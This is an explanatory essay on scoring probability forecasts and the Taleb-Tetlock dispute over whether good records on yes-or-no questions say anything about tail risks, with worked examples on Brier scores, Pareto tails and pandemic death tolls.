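# Binary prediction accuracy versus judgment about tail risks and turning points

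## How forecasters earn a record on yes-or-no questions

Probability forecasting means stating how likely a future event is, as a number between 0 and 100%, and then checking many such numbers against what happened. Meteorologists have worked this way for decades. Since 2011, large forecasting tournaments have extended the practice to wars, elections, prices and technology. In these tournaments, many people forecast the same questions and organisers score them on the outcomes. A forecaster who does well builds up a track record of scored predictions. People dispute how useful that record is when the stakes are extreme or when events depart from their recent course. The best-known parties to the dispute are Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes on the statistics of rare events, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies the accuracy of political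 forecasts.

Most of the records in dispute rest on binary questions, which resolve yes or no under rules fixed in advance. Such a question might ask whether a score on some AI benchmark will pass 80% by 31 December, or whether a prime minister will leave office before the summer. A probability forecast is the number a person assigns to "yes". A single forecast is hard to judge because a probability such as 70% is compatible with either outcome. Judging a forecaster therefore requires many forecasts and a rule for combining them.

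### Scoring a probability

A forecaster's record depends on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, rain should fall on about 30% of the days for which they said 30%, and the same should hold at the other percentages. Discrimination, which psychologists often call resolution, is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't.

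A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating between more and less likely events. Suppose 30% of a set of questions resolve yes. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which events are more likely. A second forecaster says 50% for half of the questions and 10% for the rest, and the events happen at those rates. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and has separated the more likely events from the less likely ones.

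The Brier score measures both qualities at once. For a single forecast it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; a forecaster's score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. *Calibration in Context* (2026) sets out how the average splits into parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. When 30% of them resolve yes, it is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, which is the first forecaster's score. Each of the second forecaster's two groups is 0.20 away from the overall rate, so the discrimination term is 0.20² = 0.04 and the score is 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17.

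The log score is the other common rule. In the form where lower is better, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes how developers also use both rules to train and grade language models as forecasters.

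Five invented forecasts show the arithmetic.

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bill leaves committee by March | 90% | yes | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| A chipmaker's quarterly revenue rises | 70% | yes | 0.090 | 0.357 |
| A benchmark score passes 80% by June | 60% | no | 0.360 | 0.916 |
| A minister resigns by the summer | 20% | no | 0.040 | 0.223 |
| A ceasefire collapses within a month | 5% | yes | 0.903 | 2.996 |
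| **Average** | | | **0.28** | **0.92** |

Someone who answered 50% to all five questions would have averaged a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69, both better than our forecaster's averages. If the ceasefire had held, our forecaster would have averaged 0.10 and 0.33. Five forecasts are too few to judge anyone by, because even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, one in twenty of the events they rate at 5% will happen.

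The ceasefire also shows how the two rules differ. If the forecaster had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the average Brier score would have risen only from 0.28 to 0.30, because the score for a single forecast cannot exceed 1. The average log score would have risen from 0.92 to 1.70. With a forecast of exactly zero, the log score becomes infinite, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes.

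Both rules are "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The forecast does not affect the first term on the right. The second is zero only when q equals p, so raising a forecast to look bold, or lowering it to look careful, worsens the score on average.

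### The IARPA tournaments, 2011 to 2015

The record at the centre of the dispute comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community paid for. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) traces them to a 2011 National Academy of Sciences report that urged the agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agencies' research arm, responded with a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, which held four tournaments over four years.

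In 2005 Tetlock published a study of about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, who struggled to outperform simple statistical models. But Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, and the study had no public winners or losers, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments*. IARPA wanted to know how good forecasts could get when people were trying to win.

Five university-based teams competed, each recruiting its own forecasters and devising its own ways of combining their answers. The intelligence community chose the questions, and IARPA set the metric, the Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, the team of Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

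In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe their first two years in the tournament. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. They then chose among questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would vacate office in Italy before 1 January 2012. A question stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. The team averaged each person's scores over days as well as questions, so being right early improved a forecaster's score. Volunteers received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second regardless of accuracy, but leader boards showed who was ahead.

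These papers report Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2 because they add the squared errors for "yes" and for "no". For yes-or-no questions, halving a score converts it to the 0-to-1 scale used in the table above, and the scores below are already halved.

One question from the first year was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the usual rate of such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without a deadly clash. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 0.72 on that question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. The result was embarrassing, but it is not strong evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in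 five.

At the end of each year the project selected its most accurate 2% of forecasters, known as superforecasters, and had them work together in elite teams. The first group had 60 people in five teams of 12. Mellers and colleagues found that their scores did not drift back towards the average in the second year, although sceptics had expected their luck to run out. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, superforecasters averaged about 0.13 for forecasts made in the first week and 0.04 for those made in the last. Ordinary teams with training averaged 0.20 and 0.08, and untrained people working alone averaged 0.23 and 0.13.

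Luck can't easily explain a gap that lasts through a second year of new questions. It is harder to say how much of the gap came from talent, because the project also changed the circumstances of the forecasters it selected. Superforecasters had able teammates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet know how the same people would have done without the label.

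Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that, across all four years and more than 400 questions, the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups. These groups were IARPA's official control group, the rival research teams, and a prediction market open only to intelligence analysts with access to classified information. In a prediction market, participants trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. If a comparison group averaged 0.20, for example, the project's average would be between 0.06 and 0.15.

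A study of 139 questions in 2013 and 2014 found that the project's forecasts had a 34.7% advantage over those of analysts with access to secrets. In a popular version of this result, superforecasters beat the analysts by 30%, but the winning forecasts came from a pool of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters together, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the forecasting company Good Judgment, have clarified. The research consultancy Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, attributes part of the margin to the project's statistical method of combining answers. When the project's forecasters traded in a prediction market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. The study is therefore good evidence for the project's whole method, but weaker evidence that its people forecast better than the analysts.

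### Which questions made the cut

IARPA wanted questions that would resolve soon and under clear rules, so that forecasters got quick feedback and the organisers got plenty of outcomes to score. It also wanted questions in what Tetlock, Lu and Mellers call the Goldilocks zone of difficulty. Almost nobody can beat chance at predicting whether the S&P 500 will rise or fall tomorrow, so that question is too hard. Asking whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow is too easy, because nearly everyone gives the same correct answer. The question writers therefore kept to events they judged in advance to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening, so the questions were not a random sample of everything a government might worry about.

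This design is sensible for measuring skill, as the algebra above shows. If the true chance of an event is 30%, a forecaster who says 60% scores worse than one who says 30% by an average of (0.60 − 0.30)² = 0.09 per question. A difference of that size can be distinguished from luck after a few dozen questions. When everyone's forecast is close to zero and nothing happens, everyone's score is also close to zero, and the organisers learn very little about who is better.

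The record is limited because the superforecasters showed their skill on events with middling odds, mostly a few months away.

### Two separate doubts

One doubt about yes-or-no forecasts is that a probability leaves out the size of the outcome. Suppose a government is deciding how much insurance AI developers must carry. It asks forecasters with excellent records whether a cyberattack that relies on AI will cause more than $1 billion of damage next year, and they correctly put the probability at 5%. The question resolves yes whether the damage comes to $1.1 billion or $300 billion. That difference matters for how much insurance to require, but the government can't learn from the 5% which amount is more likely. Taleb makes this kind of objection, most strongly about quantities whose rare extremes make up much of the total.

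The other doubt concerns turning points, when a quantity stops following its previous trend. Suppose a legislature wants safety-testing rules in force before AI systems reach some level of ability, and it consults forecasters who have scored well on questions about AI benchmarks. If they earned those scores in years when results climbed at a steady rate, anyone who simply extended the trend would have scored well too. The legislature therefore can't use the scores to identify which forecasters understood what was driving the trend. It would not know whom to believe about a sudden change in pace, and its rules would come too late if the pace suddenly doubled.

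Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other. If the government asked for the likelihood of every level of damage instead of a single threshold, forecasters could still base their answers on a quiet past that was about to end. Someone very good at spotting breaks in a trend could still give only probabilities on yes-or-no questions, which leave out how much is at stake.

The published dispute is mainly about size. It has run as follows:

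- **2013.** In June, Taleb and Tetlock issue a joint paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*.
- **2020.** The *International Journal of Forecasting* publishes *On the statistical differences between binary forecasts and real-world payoffs*, by Taleb alone.
- **2022.** The same journal carries *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*, by Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, with the Covid-19 pandemic as its main case. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply there with *False Dichotomy Alert*.
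- **2023.** Taleb, Richman and colleagues answer the reply in *The Probability Conflation*.

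## Why the probability of an event is not the size of the loss

Taleb's case against yes-or-no forecasts starts with a story, which he retells in the 2020 paper. A manager asks a trader whether the market will go up or down, and the trader confidently answers "up". The manager then looks at the firm's positions and gets angry, because the trader has bet on a fall. But the forecast and the bet are consistent, because the trader thought that a rise was more likely but that a fall, if it came, could be very large.

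Suppose there is an 80% chance that the market rises 1% and a 20% chance that it falls 6%. The average change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4%, so a bet on a fall makes money on average even though it loses four times out of five. If the possible fall were 2%, the average change would be +0.4%, and a bet on a rise would make money on average. The forecast probability of a rise is 80% in both cases, and a tournament would give it the same score.

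In *Real Life Is Not a Casino*, Taleb gives the example of a publisher who expects a book to flop but can still be happy to publish it because of the small chance that it sells enormously.

From cases like these Taleb builds an argument with roughly four steps:

1. People gain or lose according to how large an outcome is, and not only according to whether it happens.
2. The probability of passing a threshold leaves out how far past the threshold the outcome goes.
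3. For fat-tailed quantities, the part left out can be most of the expected loss.
4. So a good record on yes-or-no questions tells us nothing about how well someone judges exposure, and may even count against them.

The first three steps hold up well. The fourth claims more than the mathematics supports.

### What the probability leaves out

Let X be the size of an outcome, such as the number of deaths in a pandemic, and let K be a threshold. The exceedance probability, P_K, is the chance that X is greater than K. This is what a binary question asks for. The tail expectation, G_K, is the average of X over all possible cases, counting every case at or below K as zero. An insurer who pays the whole loss whenever it exceeds K needs to know G_K. If f is the probability density of X, then

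G_K = ∫ x f(x) dx, from K upward

A short argument links the two quantities. Any outcome above K consists of K itself plus some excess. The K part arises with probability P_K, so it contributes K·P_K to the average. Now cut the excess into thin layers, each of width dx. The layer at height x counts only if the outcome is greater than x, which has probability P_x, so that layer contributes P_x dx. Adding up the layers gives

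G_K = K·P_K + ∫ P_x dx, from K upward

Taleb and colleagues put this identity at the centre of their 2023 reply. For example, suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster costing more than $1 billion, and such a disaster is equally likely to cost $2 billion or $4 billion. The threshold part is $1 billion × 1% = $10 million. The layer between $1 billion and $2 billion adds $1 billion × 1% = $10 million, and the layer between $2 billion and $4 billion adds $2 billion × 0.5% = $10 million. The total expected loss is $30 million, three times the result of multiplying the probability by the loss at the threshold.

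Taleb argues that banks have made this mistake. "Value at risk", a standard measure in finance, is the loss that a firm has some small chance, say 1%, of exceeding. It doesn't measure how far losses could exceed that amount. Taleb also criticises regulators for estimating losses on defaulted loans from the average value of the collateral, even though the conditions that cause defaults also lower the collateral's value. After the wave of foreclosures in 2007, most collateral sold for about a third of its expected value.

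### Thin tails and fat tails

The second term of the identity matters little when the probability of an outcome falls fast enough as its size grows. For a Gaussian variable (the bell curve) with an average of zero, the ratio of G_K to K·P_K is 1.37 at the threshold with a 10% chance of being passed, 1.15 at the 1% threshold and 1.06 at the 1-in-10,000 threshold, and it keeps approaching 1 as the threshold moves further out. A Gaussian variable that passes a remote threshold almost always passes it by very little, so the probability times the threshold is a good estimate of the tail expectation.

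The usual model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution, in which P_x = (L/x)^α. Here L is a constant that sets the scale, and α, the tail index, sets how fast the probability falls. The smaller α is, the fatter the tail. When α is greater than 1, the layers above K add up to K·P_K/(α − 1), so

G_K / (K·P_K) = α/(α − 1)

This ratio is the same at every threshold. If α is 1 or less, the tail expectation is infinite. Taleb's standard example is the "80/20" distribution, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land. It has α = 1.16 and a ratio of 7.25.

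Now take a forecaster who says, correctly, that there is a 1% chance of a pandemic killing more than a million people. The probability times the threshold is 10,000 deaths. The expected toll depends on the tail:

| Shape of the tail | Average toll once past 1 million | Expected toll above the threshold | Chance of more than 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.15 million | 11,500 | practically nil |
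| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.5 million | 15,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 7.25 million | 72,500 | about 1 in 1,450 |

In every row, the binary forecast is 1%, and its Brier score is 0.0001 if no such pandemic happens and 0.98 if one does. A government that planned for α = 3 when the true value was 1.16 would underestimate the expected toll nearly fivefold, and the Brier score would not reflect that error.

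A fixed ratio also means that disasters in a fat-tailed quantity have no typical size. Whatever threshold someone picks for a "collapse" or a "war", the average outcome beyond it is the same multiple of that threshold. Taleb recalls in *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions* that a few observers in the early twentieth century saw a European war coming, but virtually no one foresaw that it would kill some twenty million people.

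Taleb also uses the ratio to question psychologists' decades-old finding that people overestimate the chances of rare dangers such as botulism and tornadoes. With the 80/20 tail, a person would have to use a probability of 7.25% instead of 1% for the simple multiplication to give the right expected loss. People who answer "7%" may be including the event's severity in their estimate. Taleb accepts the laboratory results in which experimenters state the odds and a fixed prize, but objects to applying them to open-ended dangers.

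This explanation is possible, but Taleb offers no experiment showing that people reason this way. The "corrected" figure also isn't always a probability, because it can exceed 100%. With α = 1.1 and a stated chance of 10%, it is 110%.

### When the probability falls and the expected loss rises

The gap would be easier to live with if the two quantities always rose and fell together. Taleb's 2020 paper has a case in which they do not. Take a lognormal variable, meaning one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, and let σ measure the spread of that logarithm. Keep the variable's mean fixed and use the mean as the threshold. Then

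P_K = 1 − Φ(σ/2) and G_K = mean × Φ(σ/2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. When σ rises from 0.5 to 2, the chance of exceeding the mean drops from 40% to 16%. The expected amount from outcomes above the mean rises from 0.60 to 0.84 of the mean. If the variable is a loss, a forecaster who correctly cut the probability from 40% to 16% would seem to be bringing good news. Venture capitalists know the benign version, in which riskier projects succeed less often but pay far more when they do.

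The result depends on the threshold, though. At five times the mean, the same change in σ raises the probability from about 0.03% to 3.6%, and the tail expectation also rises. Someone estimating the probability of exceeding this higher threshold would therefore have seen the risk increase.

A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than one standard deviation about 16% of the time. Taleb likes to ask graduate students how that figure changes if the tails get fatter while the mean and variance stay the same. Most say it rises, but it falls. Taleb's working paper fattens the tails by mixing a wide Gaussian with a narrow one. With variances of 1.8 and 0.2 in equal parts, the chance of exceeding one standard deviation falls from 15.9% to 12.0%, but the chance of exceeding three rises from 0.135% to 0.63%, almost five times as much. Taleb's remark that fat tails make rare events less frequent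 therefore holds only for moderately rare events.

### Being right and losing money

So far, the loss has equalled the outcome, but in practice harm can grow faster than the outcome, or a gain can turn into a loss as the outcome grows. Taleb's favourite case is Morgan Stanley, which foresaw trouble in the US housing market in 2007 and took positions to profit from a decline. The positions made money if prices fell a little but lost money if they fell a lot. Prices fell a lot, and the bank lost about $10 billion even though it had predicted the decline.

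A second example comes from funds that bet on calm markets. One of them, an exchange-traded note with the ticker XIV, collapsed in February 2018 after a sudden jump in volatility. Taleb simplifies the bet to a daily payoff of 1 − x², where x is the day's price move in standard deviations. The fund forecasts that the average daily move over a week will be less than 1. Consider two possible weeks of seven trading days:

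- **Steady week.** The price moves by 1 on five days and doesn't move on the other two. The average move is 0.71 and the fund makes 2.
- **Week with a shock.** The price doesn't move for six days and moves by 5 on the seventh. The average move is again 0.71, but the fund makes 6 on the quiet days, loses 24 on the last, and ends at −18.

The forecast is correct in both weeks, but part of the problem is that the fund forecast the wrong thing. Its payoff depends on squared moves, which average 0.71 in the steady week and 3.57 in the other. A yes-or-no question about whether the average squared move would stay below 1 would have separated the profitable week from the ruinous one. But the fund still wouldn't have known whether to expect a loss of 1 or 18, and the size of the loss matters more to a fund that can go bankrupt.

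### Small errors in a probability

The 2023 reply adds a new mathematical result. Suppose a planner fixes the probability and asks for the matching threshold, for example the death toll that has a 1% chance of being exceeded. With a Pareto tail the answer is

K = L·P^(−1/α)

If the planner's probability is twice the true probability, the threshold at the true probability is larger by a factor of 2^(1/α), where α is the tail index. That factor is 1.26 when α is 3 and 1.8 when α is 1.16. Cirillo and Taleb (2020) estimate in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* that the tail index for pandemics is about 0.62, which gives a factor of about 3.

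Taleb and colleagues then treat the probability as uncertain and give it a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. One of its two parameters, a, controls how much weight lies close to zero. The average threshold is finite only if α is greater than 1/a. They write that the error on the probability can be "small and controlled" while the error on the quantity "can be infinite".

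The algebra is right, but the infinity comes entirely from probabilities close to zero. When α = 0.62, a beta distribution with a mean of 1% and a = 1 has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and gives an infinite average threshold. With the same mean and a = 2, the standard deviation is 0.7 points and the average threshold is finite. If the planner can be sure that the probability lies between 0.5% and 1.5%, the threshold runs from about half to three times the central figure, which is a wide range for anyone building hospitals but not an infinite one. The result also doesn't affect a forecaster whose question already specifies the threshold.

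In a related example in Taleb's working paper, the probability of passing a threshold doubles from 2% to 4% and the tail expectation rises 37-fold. The probability doubles because α falls from about 1.23 to 1.01, close to the value at which the expectation becomes infinite. If the probability had doubled because the scale L rose while α stayed the same, the tail expectation would only have doubled. The example is a fair warning about the shape of the tail, because a yes-or-no forecast doesn't distinguish between these two cases. But a doubled probability doesn't always come with a 37-fold rise in expected loss.

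### Asking about many thresholds

The identity also suggests a reply to Taleb. The term that a single question leaves out, ∫ P_x dx, integrates exceedance probabilities, and each of those is the answer to a binary question. A series of questions about whether deaths will exceed one million, two million, four million and so on would therefore trace out the tail. Taleb describes danger this way in *Real Life Is Not a Casino*, with a 5% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more, a 2% chance of magnitude 4 or more, and so forth.

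Tetlock and colleagues agree that judging tail risk would require whole probability distributions. Statisticians can score these distributions. In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) write a standard score for a full distribution as the Brier score added up over every threshold.

Taleb answers, in a footnote to the 2020 paper, that copying an open-ended payoff takes "an infinite series of bets", which would turn a prediction market into an ordinary financial market. The working paper states this as an impossibility result, because the series would need a bet with a threshold at infinity.

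As a statement about exact copies this is correct. For an estimate, a finite ladder can do quite well. Because P_x can only fall as x rises, the answers at two neighbouring thresholds limit what the layers between them can add. Fourteen questions, each with double the threshold of the one before, run from one million deaths to about 8.2 billion, roughly everyone alive. If the true tail has α = 1.16 and stops there, correct answers to the fourteen questions place the expected toll between about 42,500 and 82,700, with no assumption about the shape in between. The true figure is about 57,700. (The 72,500 in the table above is higher because an unlimited Pareto tail includes pandemics that kill more people than exist.)

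Cirillo and Taleb themselves cap deaths at the world's population, because their fitted tail would otherwise imply an infinite average death toll. With the cap, they estimate an average of 20.1 million deaths for pandemics that kill more than 200,000, compared with 13.9 million from simply averaging the historical tolls.

The more serious problem is that forecasters may not be able to give good answers near the top of the ladder. The next table shows how much of the expected toll a perfect forecaster would capture if the ladder stopped early. It assumes a 1% chance of passing a million deaths, unlimited Pareto tails, and as many rungs as needed below the stopping point.

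| Ladder stops at | α = 3 | α = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 14,950 | 29,300 |
| 100 million | 15,000 | 42,600 |
| 1 billion | 15,000 | 51,800 |
| No limit | 15,000 | 72,500 |

Questions about thresholds up to 10 million deaths capture nearly all of the expected deaths with the thinner tail, but only 40% with the fatter one. The other 60% depends on probabilities that nobody can check against experience, and small errors in them have large effects. If a forecaster overstates the chance by just 1 in 10,000 at every threshold from 100 million to one billion, the estimate grows by 900 million × 0.0001 = 90,000 deaths, which is more than the entire correct answer.

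Ladders of yes-or-no contracts at rising thresholds already exist for economic statistics. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, study a US prediction market where people trade contracts on whether interest rates, inflation or unemployment will exceed various levels. If "above 4.0%" trades at 40 cents and "above 4.25%" at 22 cents, the prices imply an 18% chance that the figure will fall between those levels. Diercks, Katz and Wright turn these prices into daily probability distributions. The resulting forecasts of the Federal Reserve's policy rate about 150 days ahead had average errors very similar to those of professional forecasters.

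That is good evidence that ladders work for quantities that move within a narrow range. But the outermost contracts trade rarely, so their prices are often stale, and no price can go below one cent. This floor hardly matters for interest rates, but on a pandemic ladder, a price of one cent at every threshold from 100 million to one billion deaths would imply nine million expected deaths from those layers alone.

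In their paper on the Covid-19 pandemic, Taleb and colleagues propose using extreme value theory, which estimates the shape of the tail from past extremes and extends it outward. They argue that tail parameters can be extrapolated this way but exceedance probabilities can't. The method avoids asking people to tell one in a million from one in ten million, but its estimates are uncertain too. Cirillo and Taleb used data on 72 epidemics over 2,500 years, of which about 25 were large enough to inform the fit, and the range within one standard error of their estimate puts the tail exponent α between about 0.47 and 0.91. In the Covid-19 paper, Taleb and colleagues also warn that growing global travel makes the historical intervals between pandemics a poor guide to current risk. Anyone who accepts that warning has to adjust the historical curve by judgment.

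The two methods can be combined, since probabilities at two thresholds are enough to imply a shape if the tail is Pareto. A forecaster who gives 1% for at least a million deaths and 0.07% for at least ten million has implied an α of about 1.16. If the second answer were 0.1%, the implied α would be exactly 1, and the expected toll would be infinite without a ceiling on deaths. Few people could say with confidence whether they believe 0.07% or 0.1%.

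### No information, or a poor proxy?

The 2023 reply concludes that being good at predicting P_K provides "no information" on G_K. It also states a weaker version, that one cannot be a "practical proxy" for the other when the two belong to different classes of distribution.

The argument from distribution classes is that a forecaster's yes-or-no record becomes stable long before anyone could learn much from a record of the actual losses. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so errors in it are limited, and averages of many yes-or-no results stabilize quickly. Taleb's working paper puts the chance of getting 750 or more heads in 1,000 fair coin flips at less than one in a billion billion. Losses from a fat-tailed quantity have no such limit, and one event can outweigh all the others. According to the Covid-19 paper, an average drawn from an 80/20 distribution would need about 10^14 observations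 to become as reliable as an average of 30 Gaussian ones.

This is a strong reason not to treat one record as a substitute for the other. But P_K may still carry information, because a bounded quantity can completely determine an unbounded one. For example, the share of pandemics smaller than a given one always lies between 0 and 1, but anyone who knows that share exactly, and knows the distribution, can work out the pandemic's death toll. The 2023 reply similarly converts a probability into a threshold.

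The identity also shows that the tail expectation is at least K·P_K and, for a tail of a given shape, is proportional to P_K. Suppose a government doesn't know whether α is 3 or 1.16. If the chance of a million deaths is 1%, the expected toll is between 15,000 and 72,500. If the chance is 0.1%, it is between 1,500 and 7,250. These ranges don't overlap, so a forecaster who can tell 1% from 0.1% gives the government valuable information. If the choice is between 1% and 2%, the ranges are 15,000 to 72,500 and 30,000 to 145,000. These overlap heavily, so the government would learn more from someone who knew the shape of the tail. It is therefore defensible to call the probability a "poor proxy" for the expected loss, but how poor depends on whether people are more uncertain about the probability or about the shape.

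Taleb and colleagues also rely on the fact that traders cannot use fixed-sum bets to protect themselves against open-ended losses. That is a good reason not to buy a $1 million yes-or-no contract as insurance against a crash of unknown size. But a bad hedge can still be a useful signal, just as a smoke alarm gives a useful warning without paying for fire damage.

### Where yes or no is enough

Some decisions require only a forecast of the probability. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* analyzes the simplest kind, with two possible states and two possible actions. Suppose a company can spend $2 million to move its staff before a treaty deadline, and will lose $10 million if the treaty goes unsigned and it hasn't moved them. It should move them if the chance of failure is above 20%. The loss is always $10 million, so there is no tail to estimate, and a forecaster who correctly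 says 30% instead of 10% changes the decision.

Taleb accepts that such cases exist. The 2020 paper lists casino bets, the winner of a presidential election, whether a single patient survives for a set period, and whether a particular customer will buy a product. The working paper adds sports and describes revolutions and market crashes as unsuitable for prediction markets.

An event with a yes-or-no outcome can have consequences that vary in size. An election has one winner, but its economic effects can be of any size. Whether a patient survives the year is a yes-or-no question that captures only part of how long the patient lives. Similarly, knowing whether governments will sign a treaty doesn't tell us how much harm it would prevent. Many questions in the intelligence tournaments were about binary events with consequences of this kind. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office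 by January 2012. That question has a clear answer, but an Italian bondholder would also have wanted to know how far prices would move if he did.

### Can a good record count against a forecaster?

Taleb's boldest claim is that a binary forecasting record is "likely to be a reverse indicator" of real performance under some distributions. This would mean that people with better scores tend to do worse when money or lives are at stake. The examples of the trader and the volatility fund show that a correct forecast can go with a loss and an incorrect one with a gain, but they don't establish such a tendency across many forecasters.

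Someone who sells insurance against rare disasters, predicting each year that none will happen, is right nearly every year and collects a steady income, but is ruined when a disaster comes. A firm that promotes people for how often they are right could fill up with people who take this kind of risk. According to the 2023 reply, the hedge funds with the best track records turned out to be the most vulnerable in 2008. But those were records of trading profits, so they aren't direct evidence about people who score well on probability questions.

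Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, found only very weak relationships between the usual measures of forecast error and the profits from using the forecasts. This supports Taleb's view that a forecast's accuracy can differ from its usefulness, but it does not show that more accurate forecasts are less profitable.

*Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015) reports that getting the direction right is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade, which is also the trader's point. But it also reports that profits were more strongly correlated with getting the direction right than with the size of the forecasting error. This is the opposite of what we would expect if directional accuracy were a reverse indicator of profit.

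The result closest to Taleb's claim comes from language models betting in prediction markets. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) compares two groups of models, and the group with better calibration and Brier scores lost more money. Fat tails can't be the reason, because each contract pays a fixed sum or nothing. Profit in such a market depends on whether a forecaster is closer to the truth than the price is on the questions where the two disagree. A model can score well by agreeing with the market on most questions, yet lose money on the few where it disagrees and is wrong.

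## The tournament researchers' reply and the answer to it

Taleb and Tetlock started out as co-authors, and their June 2013 paper divides predictions into "binaries", which pay off according to whether something happens, and "vanillas", whose payoff varies with the size of the outcome. Options traders use "vanilla" for ordinary open-ended contracts. They write in the abstract that binaries capture real-world exposures poorly and that hedging open-ended exposures with binary bets "can be disastrous". Taleb and Tetlock blame confusion between the two partly on attribute substitution, the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one.

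In their 2022 reply to Taleb, Tetlock and colleagues write that this paper described Tetlock's and Taleb's research programmes as complementary. Taleb and colleagues answer in a footnote to their 2023 rejoinder that it says "the exact opposite" about fat-tailed variables. They add that this is why Taleb refused to take part in IARPA's forecasting exercise.

The text is closer to Taleb's reading. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure, with Implications for Forecasting Tournaments* reprints the passage that defines the two terms. Neither that passage nor the abstract describes the approaches as complementary. The passage does accept binary forecasts for events such as elections and sports results, which allows for a division of labour in which tournaments handle such events. But nothing in either text suggests that a good tournament record helps with wars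 or epidemics.

In Twitter posts in 2020, Tetlock wrote that the two collaborators had "almost converged" in the paper but that they broke over whether to put probabilities on tail risks. In another post, Tetlock wondered whether it would have been worth trying harder to finish the paper. An unfinished paper is weak evidence that its authors ever agreed on this point.

### Covid-19 and the "masquerade"

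The quarrel reached a journal because of the Covid-19 pandemic. In June 2020 a society of forecasting researchers asked Taleb and the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis to simultaneously publish their views on whether pandemic forecasting had failed. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), both thought it had. Ioannidis believed that governments needed forecasts and had received bad ones, while Taleb thought it was a mistake to ask for a single number.

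*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) lists some inaccurate forecasts. Modellers warned that reopening the US state of Georgia could bring over 23,000 deaths within a month, but 896 people died. New York's governor expected the state to need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but only 18,569 patients were in hospital when demand for intensive care began to fall. In 2009, British modellers predicted between 3,100 and 65,000 deaths from swine flu, but 457 people died.

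Taleb and colleagues reply that the forecasters would have been wrong "even if they had got their predictions right", because a single number can't describe a fat-tailed quantity. They add that forecasts change behaviour. If people stay at home because officials predict full hospitals, empty beds don't show that the prediction was wrong. This is a reasonable defence of the New York figure but a weak one of the swine flu range, since Britain had no lockdown in 2009. It also makes forecasts harder to score, because a warning that leads people to prevent the predicted outcome will look inaccurate.

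One forecast on the list of misses later came true. On 10 June 2020 Ashish Jha, director of Harvard's Global Health Institute, said the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September. Ioannidis and his co-authors included it because daily deaths soon fell below the rate Jha had assumed. Daily deaths then rose again, and the US count passed 200,000 on 22 September.

They also criticize the historical data behind Taleb's case, the 72 epidemics that Cirillo and Taleb used. Ioannidis and colleagues object that thousands of outbreaks may have killed more than 1,000 people each, most without leaving a record. In response, Taleb and colleagues drew nine random samples of 30 epidemics from the 72 and got similar tail exponents each time.

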